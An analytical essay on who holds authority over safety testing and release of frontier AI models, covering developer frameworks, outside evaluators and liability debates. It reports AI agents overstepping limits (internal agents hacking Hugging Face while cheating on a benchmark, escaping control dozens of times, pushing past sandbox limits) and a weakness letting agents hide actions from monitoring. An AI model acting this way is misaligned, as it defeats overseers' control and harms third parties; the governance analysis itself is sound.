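# Concentrated authority over the safety testing and release of frontier AI models

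## The decisions between training a model and releasing it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Only a few companies build such models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. These developers also do most of the work of finding out whether their models are dangerous. A developer picks the tests, runs most of them, interprets the scores and decides when the public may use the model. Outsiders take part, but mostly at the developer's invitation and on terms it has agreed to. People disagree about who should hold these powers, and the dispute became much more prominent in 2026.

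### From training to general release

A model usually passes through four stages on its way to the public: training, internal deployment, limited release and general release.

During training, the developer runs the computation that gives the model its abilities and saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. Testing also starts at this stage. A safety evaluation tests what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. In red-teaming, one kind of evaluation, people or programs deliberately try to make a model or its safeguards fail. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares twelve developers' policies. Nine of them set out when evaluations should happen, typically during training, before deployment and again afterwards.

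Internal deployment begins when the developer's own staff and systems start to use the model, often before any public release. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the companies hold unreleased models more powerful than anything the public can use. Models can do harm at this stage without any customer using them. Tom's Guide recounted in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that OpenAI's internal agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Earlier in the year, METR had run a pilot to assess the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. For the resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

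A developer can release a model only to selected customers or vetted users (limited release) or to more or less anyone (general release). A single product can combine the two. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the public version was meant to refuse worrying cybersecurity requests, and only users vetted under a "Trusted Access" programme could get them answered. At the time, Anthropic was keeping Mythos, its own model of similar ability, from the public altogether, according to the newsletter Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

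A model needs a sign-off, meaning approval to continue, before it moves from one stage to the next. So "the release decision" is several decisions, some made long before a launch. OpenAI's framework, which METR excerpts, requires safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches the "High" level of dangerous capability, and during development for one that reaches "Critical", whether or not OpenAI plans to sell it.

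### Five powers and three kinds of concentration

Signing off on a model involves five separate powers: choosing the tests, running them, judging the results, deciding whether to release the model, and deciding what the public learns. Many arguments about "independent testing" go wrong because people fail to distinguish these powers.

Whoever chooses the tests decides which dangers count and how much of each is acceptable. Developers do this mainly through a safety framework, a written policy on which risks they test for, what results require safeguards, and who decides. The framework centers on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which it requires stronger safeguards. The law has so far largely left companies to set these thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and signatories of the EU's Code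 of Practice must define measurable tiers of risk, but in the passages that METR reproduces, the developer sets the thresholds.

Running the tests takes labour, computing power and access to the model. It also takes skill, since an unskilled tester can miss an ability the model has. Specialists call the effort to bring out everything a model can do "elicitation", and only seven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include a commitment to it.

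Developers must decide what their test results show, even when the evidence is inconclusive. Two of them faced this problem on the same day in February 2026. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all its current cyber evaluations, meaning the tests had become too easy to track further progress. To judge whether the model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, the company fell back on a survey of 16 employees. It concluded that the model probably could not, but acknowledged some uncertainty. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the company's High level for cyber risk, but took precautions as though it had. Transformer's *Going in blind* compares the two cases. The risks differed, but each developer decided for itself how to resolve the doubt, and they resolved it in opposite directions.

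A small group inside each company usually signs off on a model's release. What to tell the public is a separate decision. The developer publishes a system card, its own account of the model's tests, risks and safeguards. If outsiders have also examined the model, the developer may have a redaction right, which is a contractual right to remove specified information from their report.

People who complain that this authority is too concentrated may mean any of three things. The first is that few organisations hold a given power. The second is that few people within each organisation hold it, as when the opinions of 16 employees help to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. The third is that one organisation holds several powers at once, as when the same company designs the safety tests, judges the results and then decides whether to release the model.

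Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. A national regulator with sole authority over releases would take the decision away from the company that ran the tests, but it would also replace several decision-makers with one. Outside testing has a similar problem because there are few testers. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report carried by Formosa Deportiva, described the large developers turning for help to "a handful of small third-party groups". METR's team inside Anthropic has six people, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

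### A model that scores just under the line

A hypothetical case shows how much can depend on who holds which power. A developer's framework requires stronger safeguards for any model that solves at least 60 of 100 hacking tasks. A week before launch, staff give the model one attempt at each task, and it solves 57.

The model scored below the threshold. But if a second attempt would have turned one in ten of the 43 failures into successes, the model would have had about four more successes, 61 in all, and exceeded the threshold. Whoever chose to allow only one attempt per task may therefore have determined the result. So may a tester who wrote hurried prompts or didn't give the model a tool that a real attacker would have.

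Judging the score is also hard. If the 100 tasks are a fair sample of the hacking that the developer worries about, the standard error of the score of 57 is √(0.57 × 0.43 / 100), or about 5 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 47 to 67. The threshold of 60 is well inside that interval, so one reader could write "below threshold" and another "cannot rule out" without either making an arithmetic mistake. The executive who signs off can then launch, wait for more testing, add the stronger safeguards anyway, or begin with a limited release. If the system card gives the score and the threshold but omits the single attempt and the deadline, nobody outside the company can tell how little testing was done.

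One of the five powers could move to an outside evaluator, while the other four would stay where they were. An outside evaluator is an organisation, other than the developer, that tests a model or reviews the developer's evidence.

Suppose the outsider runs the tests, works harder at them than the developer did, and gets 61. The developer adds a filter against hacking requests, announces that it has dealt with the problem, and launches on schedule. The outsider never tests the released version. Something close to this happened with GPT-5.5. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a universal jailbreak, a general way around the model's safeguards, in six hours of expert red-teaming. OpenAI said it had addressed the flaw, and that its own external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed that the launch version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. AISI could not properly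 test that version. Transformer accepted that the safeguards might be sound, but objected that the public had only OpenAI's word for it.

An outsider who only chose the tests could close the most obvious gap by insisting on ten attempts per task. But the developer's staff would still make the attempts and interpret the results, and they could attribute the extra successes to luck or badly written tasks.

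An outsider that only judges the results receives the 57 and can decline to call it a pass, provided that someone mentions the single attempt. All of its evidence comes from the developer. METR was in roughly this position in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assessed part of a risk report by Anthropic. METR noted that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the company's internal test suites and an internal survey on use of the model. Reviewers in this position can catch bad reasoning from the evidence, but they are much less able to make up for a test that nobody ran.

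A veto looks like the strongest of the five powers because its holder can stop the launch outright, but its use depends on what the holder is told. A holder who sees only a score of 57, below the threshold of 60, has no grounds to stop the launch. In practice, the holder could withhold consent until more tests are run, which would give it some influence over the other powers. Control over testing does not by itself give anyone a veto. A veto over public release would also come too late to affect what the model does during internal deployment.

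Freedom to publish does not let an outsider stop a launch. The outsider publishes the 57, the single attempt and the wide interval, the model launches anyway, and customers, journalists and legislators react afterwards, if at all. The value of publishing depends on how complete the account can be. In November 2026 METR, which had seen both a public and a private version of Anthropic's August risk report, concluded that the public version understated how fast the company's development was accelerating. An outsider without internal data could hardly have found that out. Anthropic's redactions then limited what METR could publish of its more detailed estimates, as Boston 25 News reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

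### How outsiders came into it

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it invited the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluations team later became METR, to test the model for dangerous abilities, but with limited access. According to a passage quoted in METR's post *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, ARC would still have needed to experiment on the final version and do its own fine-tuning (further training that can bring out hidden abilities) before anyone could reliably judge the model that OpenAI launched. METR describes this early work with OpenAI, Anthropic and others as a pilot of informal procedures. Three years later, an outside tester was again unable to properly examine the final version of an OpenAI model, GPT-5.5.

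Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, after METR introduced the idea earlier that year. Writing thresholds in advance gives some protection against wishful thinking in launch week, but a company that writes its own thresholds can also rewrite them. In the 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety measures, ASL-4, by the time a model reached the third. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the current policy had only general thresholds for ASL-4, without the detailed "warning sign evaluations" originally promised. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 text outdated and cited an October 2024 revision that had changed how the levels work.

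In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish protocols for evaluating their models for severe risks and reducing those risks. Four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks, and METR found capability thresholds in all but three of them, those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. The hypothetical case could not arise at these three companies, because their frameworks set no threshold for a score to fall below.

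Governments have built their own testing bodies, AISI in the UK and what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US. Both test models before release with the developers' permission, and developers are not obliged to act on the findings.

Outside evaluators then gained more access to the companies. METR's *Featured Research* lists a review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk in October 2025, a red-teaming exercise against Anthropic's internal monitoring of its agents in March 2026, and an investigation of the Hugging Face attack that August. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators, whose staff come from outside but work within the developer and have access to its internal systems. He made the commitment in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which cites banking as a precedent because supervisors sometimes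 sit among a bank's employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

By mid-October METR's six employees had office space and company hardware at Anthropic. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, on terms that thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged weaker than Altman had promised. Both arrangements were voluntary. The same month Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for legislation covering testing, auditing and embedded evaluators, so the head of at least one developer no longer wants such arrangements to be voluntary.

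### Four views of who should decide

Some people think the developer should keep the release decision, because it knows the model best and is accountable for what the model does. Others want independent auditors to examine the evidence before anyone relies on it. These auditors are outside evaluators who check a developer's practices or claims against a stated standard. Advocates of government approval would require a public authority to agree before the most dangerous models are released. Others would open testing to many researchers, so that what the public learns doesn't depend on a single reviewer's contract or blind spots.

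## Who approves a release inside the companies

At OpenAI, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to release a model. Anthropic's 2025 policy gave that decision to two executives, and Google DeepMind has given it to internal councils. OpenAI's published procedure is the easiest of the three to follow from the first test to the final approval.

### OpenAI's advisers and its chief executive

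The procedure is in an appendix to the April 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document meant to satisfy California and EU law, still refers readers to that appendix. But in August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, so some of these steps may change.

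OpenAI's staff begin with automated tests. For each test, they choose in advance a score that would suggest the model has crossed a capability threshold. They compile the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming, laboratory studies or tests by an outside evaluator. The group considers the scores but isn't bound by them. For example, a member could give little weight to the earlier hypothetical model's score of 57 after learning that it had only one attempt at each hacking task.

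A model that has crossed a threshold also needs a Safeguards Report, in which staff list the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards or a different kind of release. OpenAI wants the group's requests to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", so it will probably be easier for the group to ask for an additional filter than for a month's delay.

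The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which OpenAI defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Leadership decides whether to deploy and accepts any remaining risk. It also appoints the advisory group's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the final decision within the group. Leadership can also decide without the group, which OpenAI explicitly says has no power to "filibuster".

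The last rule sensibly prevents a committee from blocking an urgent fix to a released model by failing to meet. A cautious chief executive could also use the rule to hold back a model that the committee would have cleared. But the rule also lets the executive decide before receiving the committee's advice, and the advisers may have to contradict the person who decides whether to reappoint them.

Only the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, can overrule the chief executive. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. But the appendix doesn't require OpenAI to wait for the board or the committee before a launch. OpenAI promises the committee "visibility into processes", which is less than advance notice of each decision. If the board learns of a release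 afterwards, it can have the model withdrawn but can't undo what users have already done with it.

OpenAI has since added checkpoints earlier in a model's life. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment) and requires a safety review before a model advances from one to the next. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks.

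More reviews give people inside the company more chances to stop a model, but it is less clear who carries out the reviews. The November post says only that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas under the 2025 framework the group received a report on every covered model before deployment. The new wording may just be loose, or it may mean that the group now sees only some of the decisions.

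### OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for how it reported its work to users. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also reported Jain's explanation. Developers want a model that keeps working when it hits an obstacle, and GPT-6.1 Astra did this better than earlier models. But a persistent model is also more likely to get around the obstacle without authorisation.

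This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes hold back a model it has built, and weaker evidence that the developer followed its written procedure. Jain explained the reasons, but neither the statement nor the CBS report identified who made the decision, what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, or whether the board's committee took part.

OpenAI also did not say what standard it used for staying within scope. The Preparedness Framework sets capability thresholds in three areas, none of which covers this: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The closest concept in the framework is instruction alignment, which means that a model consistently understands and follows its instructions. This is one of several arguments OpenAI can use to show that a dangerously capable model is safe enough. The framework suggests ways to test for instruction alignment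 but sets no passing score.

An outsider therefore can't check whether a later model meets the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra missed. OpenAI has published some test results for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports a large improvement on a different problem: attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning succeeded 0.2% of the time, down from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards.

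### Anthropic after the 2026 rewrite

Under Anthropic's policy of May 2025, staff wrote a Capability Report on a model that might have crossed a threshold, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approved it. High-risk cases went to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic describes as an independent body meant to ensure accountability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to create the officer's post in the first version of the policy. In a later edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised to keep the post.

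Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. On its page tracking the policy's versions, Anthropic (2026) describes the main additions as Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which contain detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports, which quantify the risk from all its deployed models. In that summary, Anthropic doesn't say whether the same two executives still approve each release.

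Since 29 April, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly. These changes keep the trustees better informed, but none of them lets the Trust stop a launch. A Risk Report covers many models, so an outside review could easily come after a particular model's release.

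The Trust's other power is to appoint board members. TIME reported in 2024 that the Trust would appoint three of Anthropic's five directors by that November. When Obsolete checked in May 2025, the company's website listed only four directors. Appointing most of the board would let the Trust influence who supervises the chief executive, but it would do little to help a trustee who objects to a model due for release within a week.

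Approval at Anthropic also begins before public release. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the review that precedes internal deployment and, rather unusually, one in which Claude, the company's own model, reviews the assessment of its risks.

Who approves a release matters more when the tests are inconclusive. In February, before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automated AI research, but conceded that reaching this conclusion required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The report was a sensible precaution, but the company's own staff still decided, on partly subjective evidence, whether the model had reached the threshold.

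### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the February 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework, tests have "alert thresholds" meant to give warning before a model reaches one of these levels. An alert leads to a response plan, which "appropriate corporate governance bodies" must approve. Google gives three examples: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. A model that has reached a critical level also needs a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risks are under control. One of these bodies must find the safety case adequate before general release.

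Google's framework lists the three councils after "such as" and joins them with "and/or", so Google can choose the approving body case by case. Anyone who objects to a Google release would first have to find out which council approved it, whereas the office responsible for an OpenAI release is already known. Google has since revised the framework, and METR listed version 3.0 as current in December 2025.

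Meta, Microsoft and xAI also judge their own models against conditions they wrote themselves. Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches its critical risk threshold and the company can't mitigate the risk. Microsoft rates dangerous capabilities as low, medium, high or critical. It argues that its qualitative thresholds give it flexibility while the science is still developing. xAI relies more on numbers, but METR found no conditions for halting development in xAI's framework, no commitment to bring out a model's full abilities during tests, and no testing schedule.

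The fuller procedures at the other three companies compare as follows.

| | OpenAI (April 2025 edition) | Anthropic (May 2025 edition, with 2026 changes where known) | Google DeepMind (February 2025 edition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Company staff, with outsiders for some deep dives | Company staff, with input from outside experts | Company staff, sometimes with outside experts |
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Staff, through a Capability Report | Staff, through a response plan or safety case |
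| Who decides | Chief executive or a designated person | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An "appropriate" governance body, such as the AGI Safety Council |
| Who can overrule | The board | High-risk cases go to the board and Trust | Approval clause names nobody above the councils |
| Other powers of the board or trust | The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports | Board approves changes to the policy; since April 2026 the Trust gets regular briefings | Approval clause gives the board no role |
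| Who may amend the framework | Leadership, after a recommendation from the advisory group | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose, board approves, Trust advises | Google; approval clause does not cover amendments |
| Is outside review required? | No; OpenAI seeks it if it thinks a release warrants it | Since April 2026 the Trust can request it for Risk Reports | No; Google may seek outside help |

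OpenAI and Anthropic have recently gone further than the last row suggests. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's four new outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, will get access to some of the same internal resources as the company's researchers. Anthropic gives six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment team, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. This access helps outsiders find problems but doesn't give them a vote on the release.

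### Deciding that a rule does not apply

Anyone who can decide that the approval rules don't cover a particular model can bypass every approval step without overruling anyone.

Google's upgrade of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 models, raised this problem in February 2026. Gallagher gives the fullest account in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. She writes for the Midas Project, an advocacy group that tracks when companies change or violate their safety policies. Google had committed to new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The upgraded mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

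The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group followed up, the spokesperson added that Google had also run further safety tests, which had shown the launch to be safe. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later, with a separate model card (Google's name for a system card). Gallagher infers that the upgraded Deep Think had been running on that newer model.

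She may be right, but the timing doesn't prove it, because a reasoning mode can gain a lot on such a test by spending more computation on each problem, without any change to the underlying model. Google's first answer fails even if it was accurate. The company's commitment depended on how well the system performed, and a score that more than doubles looks like a material increase whichever model produced it. The second answer is better, because Google may have kept its promise if it did run new tests before launch. Even then, the public had only a spokesperson's word that the tests took place and the results were good.

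OpenAI had a similar dispute that month over GPT-5.3-Codex, which it treated as High for cyber risk without definitive evidence. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model at that level needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal deployment. Gallagher reports that OpenAI acknowledged its measures might not appear to meet this standard. The company called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant the requirement only for models that can also act on their own over long periods. It also said it had no robust way to test for that ability.

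I think OpenAI's critics have the better reading, because the framework's safeguard requirement is not conditional on long-range autonomy. OpenAI's reading has some support, since the framework mentions long-range autonomy when describing the risk.

 

xAI's rule was simpler. The company said in August 2025 that it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, by Gallagher's account, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A numerical limit leaves little room to argue over what a score means, but someone at xAI could still decide which models the limit covered.

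### Changing the rules

A company can also amend its framework. Whoever holds this power can move a threshold instead of deciding whether a model has crossed it.

OpenAI decides on changes to its Preparedness Framework the same way it decides on releases. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and leadership decides. The chief executive can therefore rewrite the rules that govern his own release decisions, unless the board steps in. OpenAI has stricter rules for changing its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document it wrote for regulators. Material changes to that document go before the board's committee and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, and OpenAI promises to publish them, with its reasons, within 30 days.

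Under the framework's most severe rule, OpenAI must halt development of a model that reaches the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In 2025 the company expected to update the framework before any model got that far. In August 2026 it said it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, though it stressed that this assessment was preliminary. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused the Astra work that fell short of its tightened security requirements and planned to have government agencies and independent organisations test the model before deployment. That same month OpenAI announced the rewrite of the framework. It may well have understood better by then what such a model required, but it was revising its rules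 while it had a strong commercial interest in what they would allow.

Anthropic's change to its safety levels is the best-documented case. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 without having defined the next level, ASL-4, in the detail it had promised in 2023. A spokesperson replied that the levels now referred to increasingly strict sets of safeguards, and that the company no longer had to define each one in advance. The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could change its policy at any time, citing the amendment procedure, under which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, the board approves it, and the Trust is consulted.

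The reply is partly persuasive, because Anthropic had clarified which capabilities would require more than third-level safeguards in March 2025, before Opus 4 came out. It had also published a marked-up copy of the policy showing the earlier change. But Obsolete found that the main version history left out the removal of the promise, so readers had to open the marked-up copy to discover it. A defined procedure also offers only limited protection when all the voters are company insiders.

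Anthropic made other amendments at convenient moments. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and its new policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic argued that the longer interval would prevent rushed, lower-quality testing. It also admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which testers let a model try several times and keep its best answer. On 14 May 2025, shortly before the release of Opus 4, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its third-level security standard had to cover, and called this a minor revision.

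Anthropic wrote its first policy before anyone had tested models like Opus 4, and some of its rules were bound to be wrong, so it would be unfair to treat every amendment as a retreat. The company also disclosed the missed deadline and the weak tests itself. But an outsider can't tell whether it would have made the same amendment if following the old rule had been no burden.

The law may not help much here. California requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, but Gallagher points out that Anthropic wrote a separate and much less detailed document to meet this requirement. The company can therefore loosen its more detailed policy without changing the one it is legally required to follow.

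### Votes, dissent and reasons

Under OpenAI's procedure, the chair of the safety committee makes its final decision, so the committee could formally recommend a launch even if every other member wanted to delay it. OpenAI says it will document the committee's decision and reasoning, but it does not promise to record a vote or members' objections.

If the committee recommends delay and the chief executive launches anyway, the framework doesn't require the chief executive to explain why to either the committee or the board. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, with redactions where necessary, but it could do so without revealing that the committee had disagreed. Employees, unlike the public, can ask for a summary of the test results and the committee's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information.

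The other companies' public accounts have similar gaps. Anthropic's version history lists what changed in its policy and often why, but not how the directors voted or what the Trust advised. In the replies Gallagher quotes about Deep Think, the spokesperson doesn't identify which council, if any, approved the launch.

These omissions make it hard to learn even from decisions that look right. If the Safety Advisory Group recommended holding back GPT-6.1 Astra and the chief executive agreed, the written procedure worked as intended. But the group may have been willing to release the model, and one cautious executive may have refused. The public result would be the same, but the safeguard would have depended on the judgment of the person in office.

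## The case for leaving the decision with the developer

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, thinks AI developers should be responsible for the safety of their own models. In September 2026 he said that a company unable to make its products safe should step aside for one that can, and that developers shouldn't need the government to intervene, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. When Amodei and Altman called for slower development, Sacks told them to do so and stop asking for anything in return. He rejected both an antitrust waiver and an approval process that would supersede product liability, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*.

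Sacks is a venture capitalist whose investments include SpaceX and Facebook, so he has a stake in the industry's success. But he would accept transparency and auditing standards if the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies, according to 凤凰网科技's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese account of his interview with Bloomberg.

The developers' own documents add arguments based on knowledge, speed and secrecy, though they don't always support leaving the decision with the developer. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to deploy. But the policy also says it would probably be best for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers.

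### The developer knows the model best

A developer's staff can compare a model with its earlier checkpoints to find out when a worrying behaviour began. They can search the training data to see whether a high test score reflects memorised answers. They also have the computing power to repeat a test thousands of times. An outsider who receives the model a week before launch can't do most of this.

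Everyday use inside the company also helps the developer spot changes in how its models behave. In July 2026 OpenAI described a new model that often kept trying when it reached the limits of its sandbox (the isolated environment it runs in), where earlier models had stopped and returned to the user. People who had worked with both were well placed to notice the difference.

But a developer can share much of this advantage. OpenAI's agreements with its four outside evaluators give them access to checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with its researchers, and the company expects them to "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", as ITPro reported. In a pilot review, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, had already found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. AI agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according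 to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

A developer that knows its model well may still not know whether it is dangerous. Anthropic admits that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can't argue convincingly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. The company supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

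The person who signs off on the release may not have this knowledge. The researchers who trained and tested the model know it best, while the chief executive relies largely on their reports, much as an outside reviewer would. The developer's knowledge is therefore a good reason to involve its researchers closely in testing, but a weaker reason to give its chief executive the final say.

### Some decisions can't wait

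The Hugging Face attack began with a model in training that OpenAI never intended to release, so a veto over public releases would not have prevented it. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

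OpenAI now expects to make some of these decisions within half an hour, and an outside committee could hardly meet that quickly. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a system that pages the safety, security and research teams when a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If the teams can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity.

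This is a strong argument for letting developers stop a model without permission, but it has much less bearing on who should approve starting or restarting one. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for weeks in the summer of 2026 while it gathered evidence about its safeguards, so an outsider would have had time to review that evidence. A launch can usually wait too. An outsider could have a say in these slower decisions without delaying an emergency shutdown.

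Being closest to the model does not guarantee that a developer will respond quickly, either. OpenAI conceded in August that its monitoring had not covered all training and other model use involving tools. California alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, in an attack that lasted about two and a half days.

### Fewer hands, fewer leaks

Some safety evidence is dangerous. A detailed account of how a model could help someone make a pathogen might be useful to an attacker, and a stolen copy of the model would be worse. Anthropic lists public safety and intellectual property among its reasons for redacting Risk Reports. It also cites a RAND report that found models cannot currently be protected against the most capable state attackers. All else equal, each additional person with access makes a leak more likely.

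The added risk depends on how many people already have access. Anthropic promises to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, so six outside readers would increase the readership by at most 3%. An evaluator that also works with Anthropic's rivals could be riskier than another employee, since it might pass information between the companies. But an outsider can read a report, or test a model on the company's hardware, without taking a copy of the model.

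Insiders can also be dangerous. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends controls strong enough to stop employees, including the chief executive, from using the models to cause a catastrophe. A very small group may leak less, but it also has fewer people who could notice or report an insider's misconduct.

### Who pays for a mistake

Sacks's main argument is that an unsafe release would hurt the developer itself. In a post quoted in The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*, he told the companies that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack. He added that customers already punish models that behave unpredictably, so giving up some power for reliability was good business after the Hugging Face attack. European law is moving in the direction he favours. From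 9 December 2026 the EU treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person doesn't have to prove the maker was careless.

California is now testing how much the law can make a developer pay. On 16 November, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). He also accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards, creating a public nuisance, and putting growth ahead of safety.

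California's complaint against OpenAI says the company told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are OpenAI's own reports, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that California's suit appeared to single out one company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he pointed to the technical and independent reports that followed the attack and to the company's stronger safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

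The penalties could be small. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. California's AI industry attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. But a court might count many more violations, and the state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices.

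Liability also works only if outsiders can find out what happened. California's complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. If so, the state has struggled to get the evidence it needs to hold the company responsible.

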